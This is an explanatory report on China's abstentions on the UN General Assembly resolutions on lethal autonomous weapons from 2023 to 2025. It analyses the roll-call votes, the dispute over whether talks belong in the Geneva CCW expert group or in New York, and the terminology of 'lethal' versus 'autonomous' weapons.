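# China's votes on UN autonomous weapons resolutions, 2023–2025, and the reasons it gave

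## The three resolutions and the Geneva talks they concern

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on particular kinds of weapons, but have not yet agreed on a definition. In 2023 a group of states led by Austria also took the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where all 193 UN members have a vote. The Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, that year. Resolutions 79/62 (2024) and 80/57 (2025) followed under the same title.

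China did not vote for any of the three resolutions. Its delegates gave two main reasons, one about where the talks should take place and one about the word "lethal". Both are hard to follow without knowing how the Geneva talks work and how the Assembly votes. The resolutions' titles contain the word "lethal", but most of their paragraphs use the wider term "autonomous weapons systems" (AWS).

### The Convention and its expert group

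States adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The treaty contains only general provisions, and the prohibitions are in protocols attached to it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists five, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose a further protocol on weapons that the existing ones do not cover, so a CCW treaty on LAWS would probably take that form. The 1995 laser protocol is an encouraging precedent because it banned a weapon before anyone had used it, but the parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

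By July 2023 the CCW had 126 parties, so at least 67 UN members were outside it. This gap matters when judging which forum better represents the world's states.

The parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013, after a report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* records three years of informal expert meetings from 2014, then a decision at the five-yearly review conference in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE. The group first met in 2017. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that it is "open-ended", meaning that any CCW party may take part, as may international organisations, NGOs and, as observers, other states. UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* adds academics to the list, but only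 the parties count as members.

Under its terms, published in the report of the 2025 CCW meeting (UNODA, 2025), the group "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". Members do not vote. In practice, a text passes if no party objects, and one determined objector can block it however many states support it.

This has happened often. In 2019 most states in the group spoke of "human control" over weapons, a phrase that had appeared in earlier reports. The United States insisted on removing it as a stand-alone phrase, and the final report left it out. In 2021 the group met for twenty days and adopted no substantive report. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes much of that failure to Russia and a handful of others, particularly India and Cuba. The Belgian chair had to issue the draft as a summary on his own responsibility. States have also blocked consensus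 on other weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), Russia and Cuba blocked a widely supported Irish proposal at the 2021 review conference for no more than informal consultations on incendiary weapons.

A single delegation can block even a meeting's rules of procedure. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Russia refused to confirm the rules for the parties' annual meeting unless they restricted observers, so the parties met informally for all three days. Varella writes for a disarmament group that wants a treaty, and her tone shows it, but the sequence of events she describes is a fair example of this power.

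Because the group works by consensus, every party, including China, Russia and the United States, has accepted whatever it adopts. That gives some weight to the group's best-known product, the eleven guiding principles. The experts affirmed ten of them in 2018 and added one on human–machine interaction in 2019, and the CCW parties endorsed all eleven that November. According to the principles, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to LAWS, and humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should guard against hacking and against terrorists acquiring such systems, and policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The last principle, (k), which matters most here, is that the CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the issue, though it does not call the CCW the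 only one.

The principles contain no definition of LAWS and no new prohibition, and states affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that in 2019 delegations broadly agreed to focus on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, and accepted that no clear line divides semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons. Delegations remained divided on the political question of whether existing law is enough or states need new rules.

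Four years later the group had made little progress. At its 2023 session, it converged on a rule that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. The CCW parties had affirmed much the same at their 2021 review conference, and the law already requires nearly the same thing.

At the end of 2023 the parties gave the group the more concrete job of drawing up the elements of an "instrument", again by consensus. The mandate, as UNODA reproduces it, avoids "prejudging its nature", so the instrument could be a legally binding protocol or a political declaration. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, has worked towards it through a "rolling text", a draft that he revises as talks proceed. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) lists its contents as a working characterisation of LAWS, the application of humanitarian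 law, prohibitions and restrictions, accountability, and measures to reduce risk. In October 2025 states still differed over how far the prohibitions should go and whether the measures should be legal or political. The group had ten meeting days a year and had to finish by the review conference of November 2026, or by the end of 2025 if it could.

### How a draft becomes a resolution

In New York, each resolution starts in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security, in which every UN member sits. One or more states table a draft, which gets a number beginning with "L" (L.56 in 2023, L.77 in 2024 and L.41 in 2025). The committee votes and reports to the plenary, the full Assembly. Under the General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, the plenary normally waits for that report before it makes a final decision. The same governments therefore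 vote on a text twice, some weeks apart, and can change their votes in between.

A resolution's text can also change between tabling and adoption. The draft that Austria and twenty other states tabled on 14 October 2025, L.41, included international criminal law in its list of laws that apply to autonomous weapons. The version the plenary adopted on 1 December does not mention it. Of the two earlier resolutions, only the 2024 one does. Anyone comparing a country's stated objections with a resolution therefore needs to check which version its delegate was discussing.

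Each resolution has preambular paragraphs, which give background and reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, which state what the Assembly decides, requests or calls for. A delegate who objects to a single paragraph can ask for a separate vote on it. If another delegation opposes the request, the members first vote on whether to divide the text. After the separate votes, the members vote on the approved paragraphs as a whole, but if they have rejected every operative paragraph, the whole draft is rejected. Separate votes help show which part of a text a government objected to, which a vote on the whole text can't do.

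Delegates may also explain their votes, before or after voting, in short statements on the record. The rules bar the proposer of a draft from explaining its vote on it, so Austria has to answer its critics in other statements. Any delegate may ask for a recorded vote, in which the UN prints each country's choice by name, and China's votes can be looked up only because of such requests.

Abstentions do not count as votes in the UN General Assembly, whose rules count only members "present and voting", meaning those that vote yes or no. In the plenary vote on resolution 79/62, the Assembly recorded 166 in favour, 3 against and 15 abstentions, with 9 members not taking part. The resolution had 98 per cent of the 169 votes that counted. Most Assembly decisions need more than half of the votes, and "important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds, which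 would have been 113. If all 15 abstainers, including China, had voted no, the resolution would still have passed with 90 per cent. One objection can be enough to block a decision in the Geneva talks, but an abstention in the Assembly cannot block a resolution. It mainly puts a government's reservations on record.

A government that loses the vote is not obliged to do anything, because the Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are recommendations and do not bind states the way a treaty binds its parties. The Assembly can direct the UN's own work, for instance by asking the Secretary-General for a report, convening a meeting or putting an item on next year's agenda. It cannot direct the GGE, which answers to the parties of the CCW, and can only appeal to those parties.

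### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution has four operative paragraphs. After stressing the urgency of the problem, it asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on LAWS and report to the Assembly's next session. The views were to cover humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns and "the role of humans in the use of force". He was also to invite contributions from international organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The resolution demanded very little of governments, but its fourth paragraph put the subject on the Assembly's agenda in New York for 2024. The text does not mention a treaty or negotiations, and its opening paragraph names the GGE in particular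 as the channel for dealing with the problem.

The following year's text, resolution 79/62, was much more ambitious. It has twelve operative paragraphs, and the central ones convene two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025. All member and observer states could take part in full, together with the Red Cross, civil society and industry. The consultations were to address the Secretary-General's report, including matters that the GGE might not yet have discussed in detail, which gave New York a role separate from Geneva's.

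The resolution was plainly written with objections to this in mind, because it included several assurances about the consultations. They were to take place "in full complementarity with" the GGE, support its mandate and, if possible, follow one of its sessions. The group's chair was invited to brief delegates. The resolution also urged all UN members to take part in the GGE and join the CCW, and called on the group to finish its task, preferably by the end of 2025. But the preamble reaffirmed the Assembly's own role in peace and security, with its "near universal membership and wide substantive scope". It also noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to urgently conclude a legally binding instrument on a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

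Resolution 80/57 changed direction. It returns to four operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly's only decision is to keep the item on its agenda for 2026. It provides for no further round of consultations and no new report. It encourages states "to conduct further exchanges" but sets no place, date or budget for them. Its main request calls on the CCW parties in Geneva to work towards completing the set of elements that the GGE is developing, "with a view to future negotiations".

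The preamble changed in the same direction. The 2025 version drops the sentence about near universal membership and, roughly in its place, praises the rolling text as "a significant milestone". It also cites the Secretary-General's call for states to commence negotiations, whereas the 2024 version cited his call to conclude them urgently, and it adds his remark that the CCW's work is moving in the right direction.

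The change was not simply a retreat, because in 2025 the sponsors asked for less in New York but somewhat more in Geneva. All three resolutions mention the GGE with approval, so the sponsors never proposed to abandon Geneva. The phrase about future negotiations goes slightly beyond the group's mandate, which covers the formulation of elements but does not mention negotiations.

They held to the same position afterwards. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that on 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a text calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Three weeks later the CCW review conference agreed to hold talks aimed at producing rules by 2028. According to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), opposition from the United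 States, Russia and Israel, among others, had weakened the agreement, which left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

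## How China voted, year by year

Each year from 2023 to 2025, UN members voted twice on the whole text of that year's resolution, first in the First Committee and then in the plenary. China abstained in at least five of these six votes and probably in all of them.

| Vote | Date | For | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, draft L.56 | 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
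| Plenary, resolution 78/241 | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained |
| First Committee, draft L.77 | Early November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Not against; probably abstained |
| Plenary, resolution 79/62 | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| First Committee, draft L.41 | 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| Plenary, resolution 80/57 | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained |

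Full roll calls show that China abstained in both 2023 votes. The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the verbatim record of the committee's meeting, lists China among the eight abstainers, and the UN General Assembly recorded it among the eleven in the plenary seven weeks later. Support fell by twelve votes between the two, mostly because of absences. In the plenary, held three days before Christmas, 26 members did not vote. Only three of the members that voted both times changed their position. Niger went from a no to an abstention, and Madagascar and South Sudan went from a yes to an abstention.

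China's 2024 committee vote is the only uncertain one. The United Nations press release *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts* lists the three states that voted against (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) but gives only the number of abstentions, so China did not vote no. An abstention is by far the most likely, since China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the resolution in December, but the press release does not prove it.

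In 2025 China abstained in both the First Committee and the plenary. The committee vote is in the roll calls in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The plenary vote is in a United Nations press release, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which is marked as not an official record. There is little reason to doubt it, because its seven abstainers are the committee's eight minus Burundi, which had switched to voting against.

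The totals that Løvold reports for the First Committee's vote on a successor text in October 2026 do not show how China voted.

### What kind of choice an abstention was

China abstained on autonomous weapons, although it was willing to vote against other disarmament texts. It opposed a 2024 draft on responsible behaviour in outer space, as did Russia, and in the 2025 plenary it was one of only five states to oppose Japan's resolution on a world without nuclear weapons. So, unlike some governments, China was not abstaining on disarmament texts out of habit, at least in these years.

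China also votes yes on texts about weapons treaties that it has not joined. In November 2023, at the same meeting where it abstained on autonomous weapons, it voted for the resolutions on the conventions banning cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines, though it is not a party to either convention. The closest comparison by subject is a 2025 resolution on artificial intelligence in the military domain, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. The plenary adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and China neither voted against it nor abstained. A general reluctance to vote for UN resolutions on military AI therefore does not explain why China held back from supporting the Austrian texts.

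China abstained in all five whole-text votes for which the abstainers are known. Only Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye did the same. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024, then voted against in 2025. North Korea and the United Arab Emirates both abstained in 2023, but in 2024 North Korea voted against and the Emirates voted in favour. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council to abstain in any of the five votes. France and the United Kingdom supported the texts, Russia opposed them, and the United States first supported and later opposed them.

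### The eleven separate votes of 2023

In 2023 the committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs, seven preambular and all four operative, and kept every one by a very large majority. China abstained on ten and voted for one.

The exception was the third preambular paragraph, in which the Assembly notes that new military technology, including artificial intelligence and autonomy in weapons, raises serious humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns. This general statement takes no position on where states should hold talks or what rules they should write. No state voted against it. India, which opposed the resolution as a whole, also voted for this paragraph but no other.

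The ten abstentions cover very different matters. One was on the first preambular paragraph, which affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems. China had already accepted in Geneva, through the guiding principles of 2019, that humanitarian law applies fully to LAWS, so its abstention should not be read as a refusal to accept that the law applies. Russia also abstained on this paragraph, although its delegate had told the United Nations committee earlier in the meeting that international law "fully applies to LAWS". A government can agree that the law applies and still dislike the paragraph's wording, for instance because it mentions human rights law or refers to AWS instead of LAWS.

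China's abstention on the first operative paragraph is harder to explain. That paragraph names the GGE and came closer than any other part of the resolution to endorsing the Geneva talks. The committee kept it by 154 votes to none, with 12 abstentions. China could have voted for it and abstained on the rest, but it abstained on all four operative paragraphs.

South Africa voted more selectively than China. It abstained only on the paragraph requesting a report and voted for the resolution as a whole, so the roll calls show where its objection lay. Its delegate explained afterwards that the expert group's process was still under way, that the parties to the Convention had already given their views, and that the report would be expensive. China abstained in ten of eleven votes, so its votes reveal much less about which objection mattered most. For that, readers have to rely mainly on its delegates'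 statements.

### The eleven separate votes of 2025

The committee again voted separately on eleven paragraphs in 2025, eight preambular and three operative. China abstained on all of them, as did Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

China's line was only slightly harder than in 2023, if at all. The difference is one vote in eleven, and the two drafts are different texts, so the third preambular paragraph of one may not match the third of the other. China also did not choose which paragraphs were voted on. The United States, Iran and Russia requested the votes on L.41, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a tally kept by a disarmament group. China voted for none of the eleven paragraphs in 2025, in a year when the sponsors had dropped the New York consultations and turned back towards Geneva.

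Operative paragraph 3 was the most contested. The committee kept it by 135 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions. Eight of the abstaining states then voted for the whole resolution: India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea. China could also have recorded a reservation by abstaining on the paragraph and then voted for the resolution, but it did not.

The plenary repeated all eleven separate votes on 1 December. Reaching Critical Will gives the totals but not how each country voted. Every paragraph received the same number of no votes as it had the month before, and the number of abstentions changed on only two paragraphs, by one each. China very likely voted the same way again, but the totals cannot confirm this.

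For 2024, the United Nations press release reports only the committee's vote on the whole text of L.77, so the evidence of how China voted on individual paragraphs comes only from 2023 and 2025.

### Russia, India and the United States

China's vote hardly changed in three years. The other large military powers, except Russia, changed theirs, so China's abstention took on a different meaning by comparison. The table shows a tally of how each of the four countries voted on the eleven paragraphs in the First Committee.

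| State | 2023: for | 2023: against | 2023: abstained | 2025: for | 2025: against | 2025: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Russia | 0 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| India | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| United States | 11 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Russia voted against the whole text all six times, but in both years it abstained on more paragraphs than it opposed. In 2023 it voted against the paragraphs on human rights, international and regional conferences, contributions from outside organisations and the following year's agenda. China never joined it in voting against a paragraph. Neither country supported the resolutions, but only Russia tried to defeat them.

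India changed its position the most. In 2023 it voted against the resolution in both the committee and the plenary, and it opposed the paragraph on international law, on which even Russia only abstained. In 2024 it abstained in the plenary. In November 2025 it supported eight of the eleven paragraphs in the committee and voted for the whole text, and in the plenary it neither voted against the resolution nor abstained.

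The United States moved the other way, from support to opposition. In 2023 it voted for every paragraph and for the whole resolution, though its delegate said that it did not support a parallel process outside the CCW and that the time was not right to negotiate a legally binding instrument. It supported the resolution again in the 2024 plenary, even though that text convened talks in New York. In 2025 it voted against the whole text in both the committee and the plenary, but it still voted for seven of the eleven paragraphs in the committee.

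China abstained in both 2023 and 2025, but its position relative to the other three powers shifted because the United States and India changed their votes. In 2023 the United States voted yes, while India and Russia voted no. By 2025 the United States and Russia were voting no and India was voting yes. The 2025 vote alone might make China look like the most accommodating of the three largest military powers.

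Smaller states also changed their votes, seemingly in response to changes in the texts. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all voted for the 2023 resolution in the plenary but abstained on the 2024 one, which convened the New York consultations. When the sponsors dropped the consultations in 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted in favour again in the committee, while Poland abstained. The roll calls do not record their reasons, and the timing may be partly a coincidence, but the changes are consistent with objections to a particular proposal. China abstained each year, whether the resolution requested a report, convened a meeting in New York or mainly appealed to the parties in Geneva.

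### A catalogue entry that makes China a sponsor

The UN's digital library lists twelve "additional sponsors" for General Assembly resolution 80/57, including China and Russia. It would be puzzling if this were right, because China declined to vote for the resolution and Russia voted against it.

The note adding China and eleven other countries as sponsors is almost certainly a mistake. It cites the record of the 51st plenary meeting (A/80/PV.51), but the same entry places the vote at the 52nd (A/80/PV.52). Three of the twelve supposed sponsors, China, Russia and Nicaragua, did not support the resolution. Nicaragua abstained in both the committee and the plenary, and the United Nations list of the draft's sponsors in the committee includes neither China nor Russia. Five others (Colombia, Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela) were already sponsors in the committee, so there would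 have been no reason to add them again.

The most likely explanation is that a cataloguer attached the sponsors of another resolution, which came up at the 51st meeting, to the wrong entry. The roll call alone does not disprove the note, because sponsoring and voting are separate acts. But it would have been extraordinary for China and Russia to sign on as late sponsors of this text before China abstained and Russia voted no, and a wrong meeting number is a much simpler explanation.

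## China's first reason: the talks belong in Geneva

Zhang Junjie, the Chinese delegate, explained his country's abstention to the First Committee on 1 November 2023, soon after the vote. China had abstained because the draft addressed neither of his two concerns, the first of which was about the forum. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, he called the CCW "the proper venue" for discussing LAWS and said that new discussions in the General Assembly would have "a negative impact on the existing process". He added that many countries had expressed the same position.

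Zhang considered the CCW the right place for the talks, as did many other governments, including several that voted for the resolution. Zhang also predicted that talks in New York would damage the ones in Geneva, a prediction that can now be compared with three years of events.

### What China said in 2024 and 2025

On 6 November 2025 an unnamed Chinese delegate explained the abstention on L.41 in similar terms. According to the automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), the delegate called the CCW "the appropriate forum", welcomed the GGE's progress since the previous year, and said the priority was to "stay focused on the GGE process and avoid any disruption to it". The software transcribed "LAWS" as "loss" in the sentence about the forum, so other individual words may also be wrong.

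Even so, the argument had softened by 2025. In 2023 Zhang had said outright that discussions in the General Assembly would do harm, and had presented the forum as one of two faults in the text. The 2025 statement does not mention the Assembly in this passage, and its warning about disruption is not tied to anything in the draft. China's delegate found only one fault in the 2025 text, its treatment of the word "lethal", and the remark about the forum was closer to a general reminder. The change makes sense because the sponsors had by then dropped the New York consultations.

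China also explained its vote in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's list of ten explanations of vote on that year's draft includes China's but does not give the wording. The closest available text is China's general statement on conventional weapons to the same committee that October, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The statement calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for LAWS, and China used the same phrase in its general statement in October 2025. China's view of the forum therefore seems to have stayed the same throughout, even if its delegates pressed the point less hard in 2025.

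### The case for Geneva

Zhang didn't explain how talks in New York would cause harm. According to the United Nations record, other delegations at the 2023 meeting gave more of the case for Geneva. Russia's delegate said that all the key states working on these weapons take part in the GGE, and that the group balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. The United States stressed that the CCW brings diplomats together with military, legal and technical specialists. Poland's delegate thought that other forums often lacked the technical and diplomatic capacity for the subject.

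The point about participation is probably the most important, because a rule on autonomous weapons achieves little if the states best able to build them ignore it. Consensus makes agreement in the GGE slow, but any agreement then includes those states. A majority in the General Assembly could endorse much stricter rules, but the few governments that voted no could ignore them.

A second forum may also weaken the bargaining in the first. Suppose a government wants a ban but can get only modest restrictions in Geneva. If Geneva is the only place to negotiate, the government has a reason to accept the restrictions and try to build on them later. If it expects a friendlier majority in New York, it may prefer to hold out. A government that wants no new rules can also cite the New York talks as a reason to do less in Geneva.

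This worry has a precedent. While the CCW parties were discussing cluster munitions, other states negotiated a separate treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, through the Oslo process. Brazil's delegate complained to the committee in 2023 that such a "parallel negotiating process" was inconsistent with strengthening the CCW. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the cluster munitions treaty, and those who want the talks kept in Geneva fear the same outcome for autonomous weapons.

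But the precedent only partly supports China's position. The Oslo process produced a treaty, whereas the CCW parties never adopted a protocol on cluster munitions. China's vote for the 2023 resolution on the treaty also suggests that it does not reject every agreement that states reach outside the CCW, although supporting a finished treaty is easier than welcoming a rival negotiation while it is under way. And Brazil, despite its complaint about the Oslo process, co-sponsored the 2025 draft on autonomous weapons, so it evidently did not expect this text to lead to a repeat of that experience.

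### The sponsors' reply

Austria and its co-sponsors answered the objection mainly through the wording of their resolutions, which describe the work in New York as complementary to the GGE. Other supporters argued the point more openly. Indonesia's delegate told the UN committee in 2023 that the draft was a crucial step towards a dialogue that included states outside the CCW. Argentina, which had proposed a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons, also welcomed the chance to hear from governments that do not usually take part in Geneva. A year later, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* described the planned New York consultations as the first talks to include all states.

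That description is a little generous because the GGE admits outside states as observers, though observers cannot block anything. Iran, which abstained alongside China, argued in 2023 that the group should focus on the Convention's members and not try to broaden its reach. The Assembly is where UN members outside the treaty can discuss these weapons as equals.

China's own broader position gives this argument some support. In the October 2025 statement, the Chinese delegation said that states should ensure the equal right of all countries to take part in conventional arms control and that developing countries should have a stronger voice, and it backed the UN's role "as the main channel". A Chinese diplomat could reply that more countries should join the CCW, and the same statement does call for making the existing mechanisms more universal. This is a reasonable long-term answer, but it does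 little for a government outside the treaty today.

The other part of the reply concerns the veto that consensus gives each state in the GGE. Egypt's delegate said in 2023 that the group had made minimal progress, and blamed states that resisted new rules because they believed they could keep "absolute dominance" in the technology. On the afternoon of the 2025 vote, Austria made a related complaint about the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus in Geneva. According to UN Transcripts, its delegate said that the Conference could not be "held hostage by consensus, interpreted as a veto".

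The two camps are largely describing the same consensus rule, one as a guarantee that the major military powers will agree to any result and the other as a veto. Which description matters more depends on whether those powers would ever accept meaningful limits on autonomous weapons, and neither side can show that in advance.

The sponsors' claim to be complementing Geneva is formally accurate, since the Assembly cannot give the GGE instructions, but it is more debatable politically. In 2025 Russia's delegate described the plan to keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda as an attempt to put pressure on the Geneva group. A yearly appeal from some 150 governments does seem intended to do that, although urging the group to finish its work is different from setting up a competitor.

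China's prediction of harm has not held up especially well. After the committee's vote in 2023, the CCW parties gave the GGE a more concrete mandate than before. China took part in the New York consultations in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists it among the first speakers on 12 May, after a briefing by the GGE's chair. Six months later, China's delegate welcomed the group's "positive progress" over the previous year. It is impossible to know whether the group would have moved faster without the New York consultations.

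### States that preferred Geneva and voted yes

Zhang was right that many countries shared his view of the forum. The United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Poland spoke in favour of the CCW at the same 2023 meeting, according to the UN's record. The American delegate called it "a uniquely appropriate forum". The South Korean delegate wanted the GGE to remain "the central and unique forum" and warned against undermining it or setting it an arbitrary deadline. The United States and Australia did not support a parallel process.

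All five voted for the resolution. They also had more reason than most states to protect the GGE, because they had submitted draft articles to it with Canada and the United Kingdom in March 2023. If the talks had moved to New York, states might have stopped considering their proposal.

Delegates from four countries explained why the draft did not worry them. Its main practical request was for a report by the Secretary-General, which the United States thought could contribute to the GGE's work. Australia expected the report to add momentum in Geneva by bringing in a wider range of views, and Japan hoped for "new inputs". Poland cared most about keeping the subject tied to the GGE, and found that the text did this satisfactorily.

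These governments also preferred Geneva, and some shared China's fear of a second track, but they disagreed with China about what this draft would do. A preference for Geneva therefore cannot by itself explain why China abstained in 2023. China must either have expected more harm from the report than these governments did or have had another reason to hold back. Zhang gave such a reason in his second concern.

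The argument was stronger in 2024, when the sponsors did propose talks in New York. Reaching Critical Will gives the committee's vote totals for nine of that year's twelve operative paragraphs. Between 18 and 20 states abstained on each of paragraphs 7 to 11, which most likely set up the consultations, compared with 8 to 12 on each of the other four. The totals do not show which additional states abstained, but roughly ten governments seem to have had reservations about the New York meeting that they did not have about the rest of the text.

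Some governments stated the objection directly. India said it abstained because the GGE was already addressing "the full range of challenges and concerns" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote*, 2024). Russia voted against the resolution. Its delegate said that the draft pursued an unacceptable goal, and listed paragraphs 7 to 12 among those Russia had opposed (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). If the forum were China's only reason for abstaining, 2024 would be the easiest of the three years to explain.

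### After the sponsors turned back to Geneva

China's argument for Geneva is harder to make against the 2025 draft, which dropped the New York consultations and addressed its main request to the CCW parties. If China's chief concern was to keep the talks in Geneva, the draft gave it most of what it wanted.

India, which voted yes that year, behaved like such a government. According to UN Transcripts, its delegate told the committee that the CCW was still the appropriate forum and acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate India's concerns. India had held the same view of the forum the year before, but it changed its vote when the text changed. It limited its reservations to individual paragraphs, abstaining, for instance, on the one about international law because it did not think human rights law belonged in the committee's work.

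Neither China's opinion of the forum nor its vote changed. The draft still contained a little that a defender of Geneva might dislike. It kept the item on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, mentioned the New York consultations in its preamble, and encouraged "further exchanges" without saying where they should take place. A cautious government might have seen these as a way for talks to resume in New York later, and China's plea to avoid "any disruption" may have been meant to prevent that. But China also abstained on paragraphs that had nothing to do with the forum, including the one on international law.

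Russia and Israel, which both voted no, objected instead that the sponsors of the 2025 text were prejudging the outcome of the Geneva talks. Israel's delegate said the wording implied a move towards a legal framework, which was "clearly not the mandate of the current group". Russia's delegate said the paragraph about future negotiations amounted to revising that mandate. This objection is more precise than China's because it explains how a resolution could interfere with the Geneva talks even while directing states to them. China abstained on the same paragraph, but its delegate did not make this argument. The argument would also have been hard to reconcile with China's declared support for negotiating a legally binding instrument, although that support is conditional.

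China's preference for holding the talks in Geneva therefore explains little of its abstention in 2025. Its delegate's specific criticism of the draft that day was about lethality, so that is the more likely reason for the abstention, at least among those China gave publicly.

### The Assembly's resolutions on military AI

The 2025 plenary vote on military AI suggests that China does not generally object to the General Assembly taking up weapons questions. China very probably voted for that resolution, since it was present to abstain on autonomous weapons in the same batch of votes.

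There is less evidence of how China voted on the resolution's 2024 predecessor, 79/239. Reaching Critical Will gives the plenary result as 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, but does not show how each country voted. It also lists the delegations that explained their votes in committee, and China is not listed for that draft or for the 2025 draft, L.46. China explained its abstentions on the autonomous weapons drafts every year, so its silence on the military AI drafts suggests that it had no serious objection, though it does not prove how China voted in 2024.

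China's record on military AI is compatible with what it said about autonomous weapons, since one can fairly treat the two as different subjects. Zhang objected that new talks would disturb an existing process, and military AI as a whole had no equivalent of the GGE to disturb. Pakistan made much the same distinction in 2023. Its delegate told the United Nations committee that talks on LAWS should continue in the GGE, while other disarmament bodies dealt with the broader military uses of AI and avoided duplication. Pakistan nevertheless voted for the resolution, and for every paragraph of it.

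### What the Geneva talks produced

China can take some encouragement from the review conference of November 2026, which set a target of 2028 for new rules but left open whether they would be legally binding. In Geneva, governments that had voted against the General Assembly's resolutions accepted a timetable that an Assembly majority could not have imposed on them. Because the parties decide by consensus, China also accepted the timetable, or at least did not block it.

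The sponsors can also claim some credit for the agreement, which came after the Assembly had repeatedly taken up the subject over three years. The Assembly's pressure did not stop the Geneva talks and may have sped them up. The CCW parties still took thirteen years to agree to start writing rules, and unless they change how they make decisions, any one of them will be able to block the result in 2028.

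## China's second reason: the word "lethal" and the conditions for a treaty

Zhang's second concern, raised in November 2023, was that the draft overlooked "lethal" as a key factor. He told the United Nations committee that the draft therefore confused lethal autonomous weapons systems with autonomous weapons systems, which he called "two different concepts". He thought this would complicate the talks and make consensus harder.

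The choice of term affects which weapons a future treaty would cover, and China has proposed a very narrow description of the weapons it should cover.

### Which term the resolution uses where

Zhang was right that the text mixes the two terms. The table shows where each appears in the adopted text of resolution 78/241.

| Part of the text | Term | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Lethal autonomous weapons systems | |
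| 1st preambular paragraph | Autonomous weapons systems | International law applies |
| 3rd preambular paragraph | "Autonomy in weapons systems" | Concerns about new military technology |
| 4th preambular paragraph | Autonomous weapon systems | Arms races, proliferation and other risks |
| 5th preambular paragraph | "Lethal" only in the GGE's full name | Praise for the Geneva talks |
| 8th and 9th preambular paragraphs | Autonomous weapons systems | Work by outside organisations and the Secretary-General |
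| Operative paragraph 1 | Autonomous weapons systems; "lethal" only in the GGE's name | Urgency of the problem |
| Operative paragraph 2 | Lethal autonomous weapons systems | Request for a report |
| Operative paragraph 4 | Lethal autonomous weapons systems | Next year's agenda item |

The other four paragraphs contain neither term. The statements of principle and concern mostly use the wider term, while the paragraph with the main practical request uses the one China prefers.

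China's separate votes do not follow this distinction. It abstained on operative paragraphs 2 and 4, which both contain the word "lethal", and the only paragraph it voted for does not contain it. The terminology therefore cannot explain those two abstentions, although a delegation can still dislike the terminology of a text as a whole.

Zhang himself also left out the word "lethal" when, in the same statement, he supported a future treaty to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons systems". He spoke in Chinese and the record is a translation, so this proves little about his intentions, but it shows how easily the two terms are confused.

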